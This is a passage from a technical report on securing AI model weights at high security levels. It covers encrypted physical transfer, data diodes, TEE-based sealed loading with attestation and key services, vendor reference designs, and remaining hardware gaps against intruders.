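However, only the training account needs the exception, because weights move from training to inference. Inference sends out little except answers, so a lab can keep the limit on inference's outbound traffic even during a promotion.

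### Encrypted drives between weight enclaves

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues requires each weight enclave, the isolated zone that holds the weights, to be in a single facility. It allows a lab to have several enclaves but not to connect them directly by network. Anything too large for the outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

This is slower to start than a network copy, but it can move a lot of data. A courier who delivers a 2 TB drive within a day averages 185 Mb/s, and a second drive doubles that. For a lab that promotes one checkpoint a month, the delay is a minor drawback.

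A remote intruder gains very little from this exception, because somebody in the building has to attach the drive and no connection stays open between promotions. The draft also requires at least two authorised people to be present in the protected areas, and two people to approve sensitive operations on weights. One of the approvers must belong to the most strictly vetted of five staff levels.

Insiders remain a danger, because a 20 TB drive holds ten of the example lab's checkpoints and whoever prepares it could add nine that nobody approved. A second person should compare everything on the drive with the release list before it leaves. The decryption key should travel separately in case someone steals the drive on the way. The drive also shouldn't go back to training, since an intruder at the receiving end could have put code on it.

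The draft places both training and inference in weight enclaves but doesn't require a separate enclave for each. If they share one, promoting a checkpoint from training to inference isn't subject to the outbound limit and needs no drive, but the limit also doesn't separate the two. An intruder who got from the inference systems to the training storage would find all 400 checkpoints, although each would still take 185 days to send out of the enclave. Two enclaves would isolate training and inference better, but every release would need a courier.

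The rule is hardest to follow in training runs that span several sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that geographically distributed training "may prove infeasible" or may need very different methods. Their one example of such a method, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day on physical media. A connection limited to 1 Mb/s would be too slow for today's updates, because a compressed update of 20 GB takes 44 hours to send and a frontier run may produce several a day.

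The draft also sets no figure for the outbound limit and leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance connection can withstand attacks by the most capable states. They allow such connections in the wider SL5 network outside the enclaves, with at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in series so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic. They invite evidence on the question and say it may change the requirements.

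### Data diodes

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. A common kind is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other, so the receiving side has no hardware for sending anything back. A firewall can enforce the same rule in software, but an intruder who takes over the firewall can change the rule.

Ordinary internet protocols rely on replies, which a diode blocks. The receiver can't report a missing piece or request it again, so the sender includes redundant data or sends the whole file more than once. The receiver then checks the result against the signed manifest. At 10 Gb/s, sending the 2 TB checkpoint twice takes 53 minutes.

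A data diode from training into inference protects the training side because no message can travel back. An intruder in inference can't request another checkpoint, report a false result or attack the copying program. Every promotion has to be a push from training, even if an administrator misconfigures the permissions.

A diode does not limit what training sends. If an intruder controlled the sending program, a 10 Gb/s diode could deliver all 400 checkpoints to inference in about a week. Diodes usually protect secrets by letting data enter the secret side but not leave it. A promotion moves data the other way, out of training, so the narrow promotion job still has to decide what may leave. A diode also lets altered weights through, so inference still has to check the signature.

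Inference must return answers, which a diode pointing inward can't carry, so the weights that have arrived need separate protection. The lab could add a second, much slower diode pointing outward. With 10 Gb/s inward and 1 Mb/s outward, a checkpoint would arrive in 27 minutes but take 185 days to leave. Promoting a checkpoint would never require changing the outward limit.

Two diodes in opposite directions form a two-way connection, so an intruder could send commands in through one and receive data through the other. They are still better than an ordinary cable because the lab can set a different speed and different checks for each direction. The outward diode could be limited to plain text, with a maximum length for each answer. An intruder could still hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking text, but the speed limit would restrict how fast they could send them out.

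Under the SL5 draft, a lab probably couldn't run a diode straight from one weight enclave to another, because the ban on direct network connections has no exception for one-way links.

### RAND's secure inference data centres

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) presents a design for whole facilities that run trained models and protect them at SL5. The design divides the facility's systems into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes. The rules for communication between the parts are formally verified, meaning engineers have proved mathematically that they have the intended properties. Components have only the features they need, which leaves attackers less to exploit and engineers less to verify.

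RAND accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as operating constraints. A new checkpoint with the same architecture is only new data, so the facility could load it without other changes. Because the software is fixed, promoting a model with a different architecture would probably require the lab to verify and install new software first.

Because of these constraints, RAND doesn't propose the design for general use. It recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

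RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable, but it now considers that an SL5 facility can be built with proven technology if it only runs finished models. The two judgements are compatible, because such a facility is far easier to secure than a company where researchers train new models. The newer judgement rests on a design that has not been tested against attackers, and RAND recommends starting detailed design and prototyping.

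Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices a few months earlier in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer works at RAND). They began with the losses that an AI data centre has to prevent, listed the steps in its work, and cut every step and feature it could do without. This left a special-purpose facility with fixed software, no networking, few staff on site and tight control over what is brought in. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

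Their facility also tolerates delays and intermittent operation, so staff could collect a batch of answers, inspect it and carry it out on physical media, with no outward link. This could work for a scientific analysis that takes days, but not for a chat assistant or an agent that has to run a command and read the result every few seconds.

### Sealed loading, step by step

Diodes and drives require a building that the lab controls, but sealed loading also works in a cloud account. The weights stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and a key service releases the key only after hardware attestation confirms that the machine is running approved software.

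The method depends on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. The hardware also disables debugging tools inside it. AWS, Google Cloud and Azure all offer some form of TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to load a model into one:

1. The lab encrypts the checkpoint with a data key. A key service then encrypts the data key with a second key, which never leaves the service.
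2. The lab copies the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key to ordinary storage in the inference account.
3. An inference machine starts the loading software in a TEE. As it starts, the hardware records digests of the software, beginning with the first code that runs.
4. The TEE creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the digests and the temporary public key.
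5. The TEE sends the document and the encrypted data key to the key service.
6. The key service checks the hardware's signature and compares the digests with those of the approved software. If they match, it decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The TEE recovers the data key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

All these messages pass through ordinary programs on the same machine, which an intruder may control. The intruder can't decrypt the reply in step 6, because only the TEE has the temporary private key. The public key has to be inside the signed document, because otherwise the intruder could substitute their own and read the reply.

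According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the processor's TEE then encrypts the weights again before sending them over the connection to the GPU, which decrypts them into a protected region of its memory once its own secure components have verified the environment. A lab can attach a GPU that lacks these features to the processor's TEE, but the weights then cross the connection unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe that approach as "not airtight".

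The GPU has to decrypt the weights because methods for computing on encrypted numbers are still too slow for a large model.

### NVIDIA's reference designs

NVIDIA has turned this procedure into a design for companies that want to run a developer's model in their own data centre. These companies operate the machines but must not get the weights, so their position is much like that of an inference account whose administrators the lab doesn't fully trust.

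Kubernetes still schedules where each program runs, but every group of containers runs in its own small, protected virtual machine. A cluster administrator can stop the model but can't read its memory. The attestation covers the hardware, the system inside the virtual machine, the policy it runs under and the state of the GPU. In NVIDIA's design, the model's developer keeps control of the keys. A second NVIDIA design applies the same encrypted delivery and key release to ordinary virtual machines.

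The container design had its first general release in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*. Its parts are open source except for the key vault, which must be a hardware-backed product. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the companies using its technology to protect models on customers' premises. Although this is a vendor's account of its own customers, it shows that sealed loading has moved beyond research.

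Model size is a harder problem for a frontier lab. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list single H100 and H200 GPUs and a mode for several H100s. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so the example lab's 2 TB model needs at least 15 of them, and data about the model and its users must travel between the chips. Pattern Labs and Anthropic exclude the security of those connections from their analysis, while the SL5 draft requires hardware encryption for them.

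Some newer proposals are less developed. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports on the Weight Custody Manifest from the security company OPAQUE. The manifest's public demonstration uses synthetic attestation evidence instead of evidence from real chips.

### One key for each checkpoint

Sealed loading can distinguish the inference account's legitimate reads from an intruder's, which permissions can't do. As long as the TEE and the key service remain secure, an intruder who copies all 3 released files can't run them elsewhere.

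Each checkpoint needs its own key for this to protect unreleased models as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend generic loading software that works with many models. Suppose the example lab encrypts all 400 checkpoints with one key, and a faulty replication rule delivers them all to inference. The intruder couldn't read an unreleased checkpoint, but could load it with the approved software, which would receive the key, and then query the model. With separate keys, the key service could withhold the key for any checkpoint that isn't on the release list.

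Another reason to use more keys is that every encryption method limits how much data one key can safely protect, and weights are large enough for the limit to matter. AES-GCM, a widely used method, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in a single operation, so a 2 TB checkpoint has to be split into at least 30 pieces.

### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the key service:

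| Location | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud provider's key service, in the lab's account | Easiest to set up, and may check attestations itself | An intruder with administrator rights can change the policy and decrypt the weights, and so could the provider |
| A machine that the lab runs itself | A cloud intruder can't edit its policy | The lab has to build it securely, check attestations correctly and protect an outside connection |
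| Inside the TEE | The key never leaves protected memory | Hard to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage for the key |

They read RAND's 2024 recommendations for SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring a key service inside the TEE.

With the first option, the key service belongs in an account that no receiving account can administer, because anyone who can edit the key's policy can in practice also decrypt.

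For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when a machine has to load the weights. An intruder then can't request a key at other times. However, a machine that crashes overnight may have to wait for somebody to reconnect the service, and that delay would hardly be acceptable for a busy public product.

In either case, the key service should record every request. If 64 machines run the model, the lab can expect 64 key releases at each launch and should investigate any more than that.

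### What an intruder in the inference account can still do

Sealed loading doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it runs. They can send it any prompt, and with enough answers they can train another model to imitate it. For this reason, Thiergart and colleagues list outputs among the assets that need protection. An intruder can also shut the service down or delete its files.

The encrypted weights are also worth stealing, because a thief can store them until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption, possibly years later. The inference bucket that holds them therefore still needs narrow permissions and an outbound limit.

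An intruder can reach the weights more quickly through a retired version of the loading software. Suppose the lab finds a flaw in version 1 and replaces it with version 2. The intruder starts version 1 on genuine hardware, and the attestation correctly identifies it. If version 1 is still on the approved list, the key service releases the key, and the intruder uses the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave". It resembles the rollback attack on signed models, and the remedy is similar. When a lab retires a version, it has to withdraw that version's approval at the same time.

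The current version can have flaws too. It processes files, network replies and prompts that may come from an intruder, and a mistake in handling them could let the intruder run code inside the TEE. Small, simple software is safer than a general-purpose inference server, which might include a function that writes the weights to disk. Attestation would confirm only that the server was the approved one. The key service must also refuse software running in debug mode, which lets an intruder watch what happens inside the TEE.

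An intruder may have more success attacking the system that builds the loading software. If they insert code there before the lab approves the result, the hardware will attest to the altered version and the key service will accept it. Reproducible builds guard against this by having two teams compile the same source code separately and compare the outputs, which should match byte for byte. The intruder then has to alter both builds in the same way or hide the change in the source code, where reviewers can find it.

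Experience at smaller AI providers gives some reason for caution about TEEs, since a provider that uses them for everything can evidently still be suspected of a leak. A researcher planted fake secrets in prompts to see whether anyone would use them, and somebody did. Miller reports that OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala, which runs models only in TEEs. The case is weak evidence about how well TEEs protect weights, because it concerned users' prompts and involved very few providers.

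### Gaps in the hardware

Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial AI chips don't yet meet the SL5 requirements, and they name three gaps.

NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely partly on the host processor's trusted execution environment (TEE) to isolate their memory and verify their code, so an intruder who breaks that TEE can undermine the GPUs' protection too. The draft calls for chips that control their own memory and can refuse access whatever the host machine does.

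Chip makers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. The weights have to be unencrypted inside the chip during a calculation, so someone with the right equipment and access to the machine might be able to read them there. The draft asks for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, such as a mechanism that erases the data when it detects interference. Until chips have this, sealed loading is weakest in a building the lab doesn't control, which is where NVIDIA's designs place the model.

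The remaining gap is that a compromised host might run approved operations in an unapproved order. For example, a GPU must be allowed to copy a block of memory and to return a result to the host, but the host might combine these operations so that the "result" is a block of weights. Checking the signature on each operation doesn't prevent this.

Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible remedies. One is for the chip's firmware to check the sequence of operations as well as each operation, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the processor. The other is to merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. A lab could do this without waiting for a chip maker, but its software would become more complicated. The draft doesn't settle whether either method is practical for training and research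 as well as inference.

The draft doesn't assess Rubin, the newer NVIDIA generation that VentureBeat compares with Blackwell. New protections take years to reach a data centre because engineers have to design them into the chip before manufacturing starts. Thiergart and colleagues therefore advise labs to give chip makers their requirements during the design phase, and list whether suitable chips will arrive in time as another open question.
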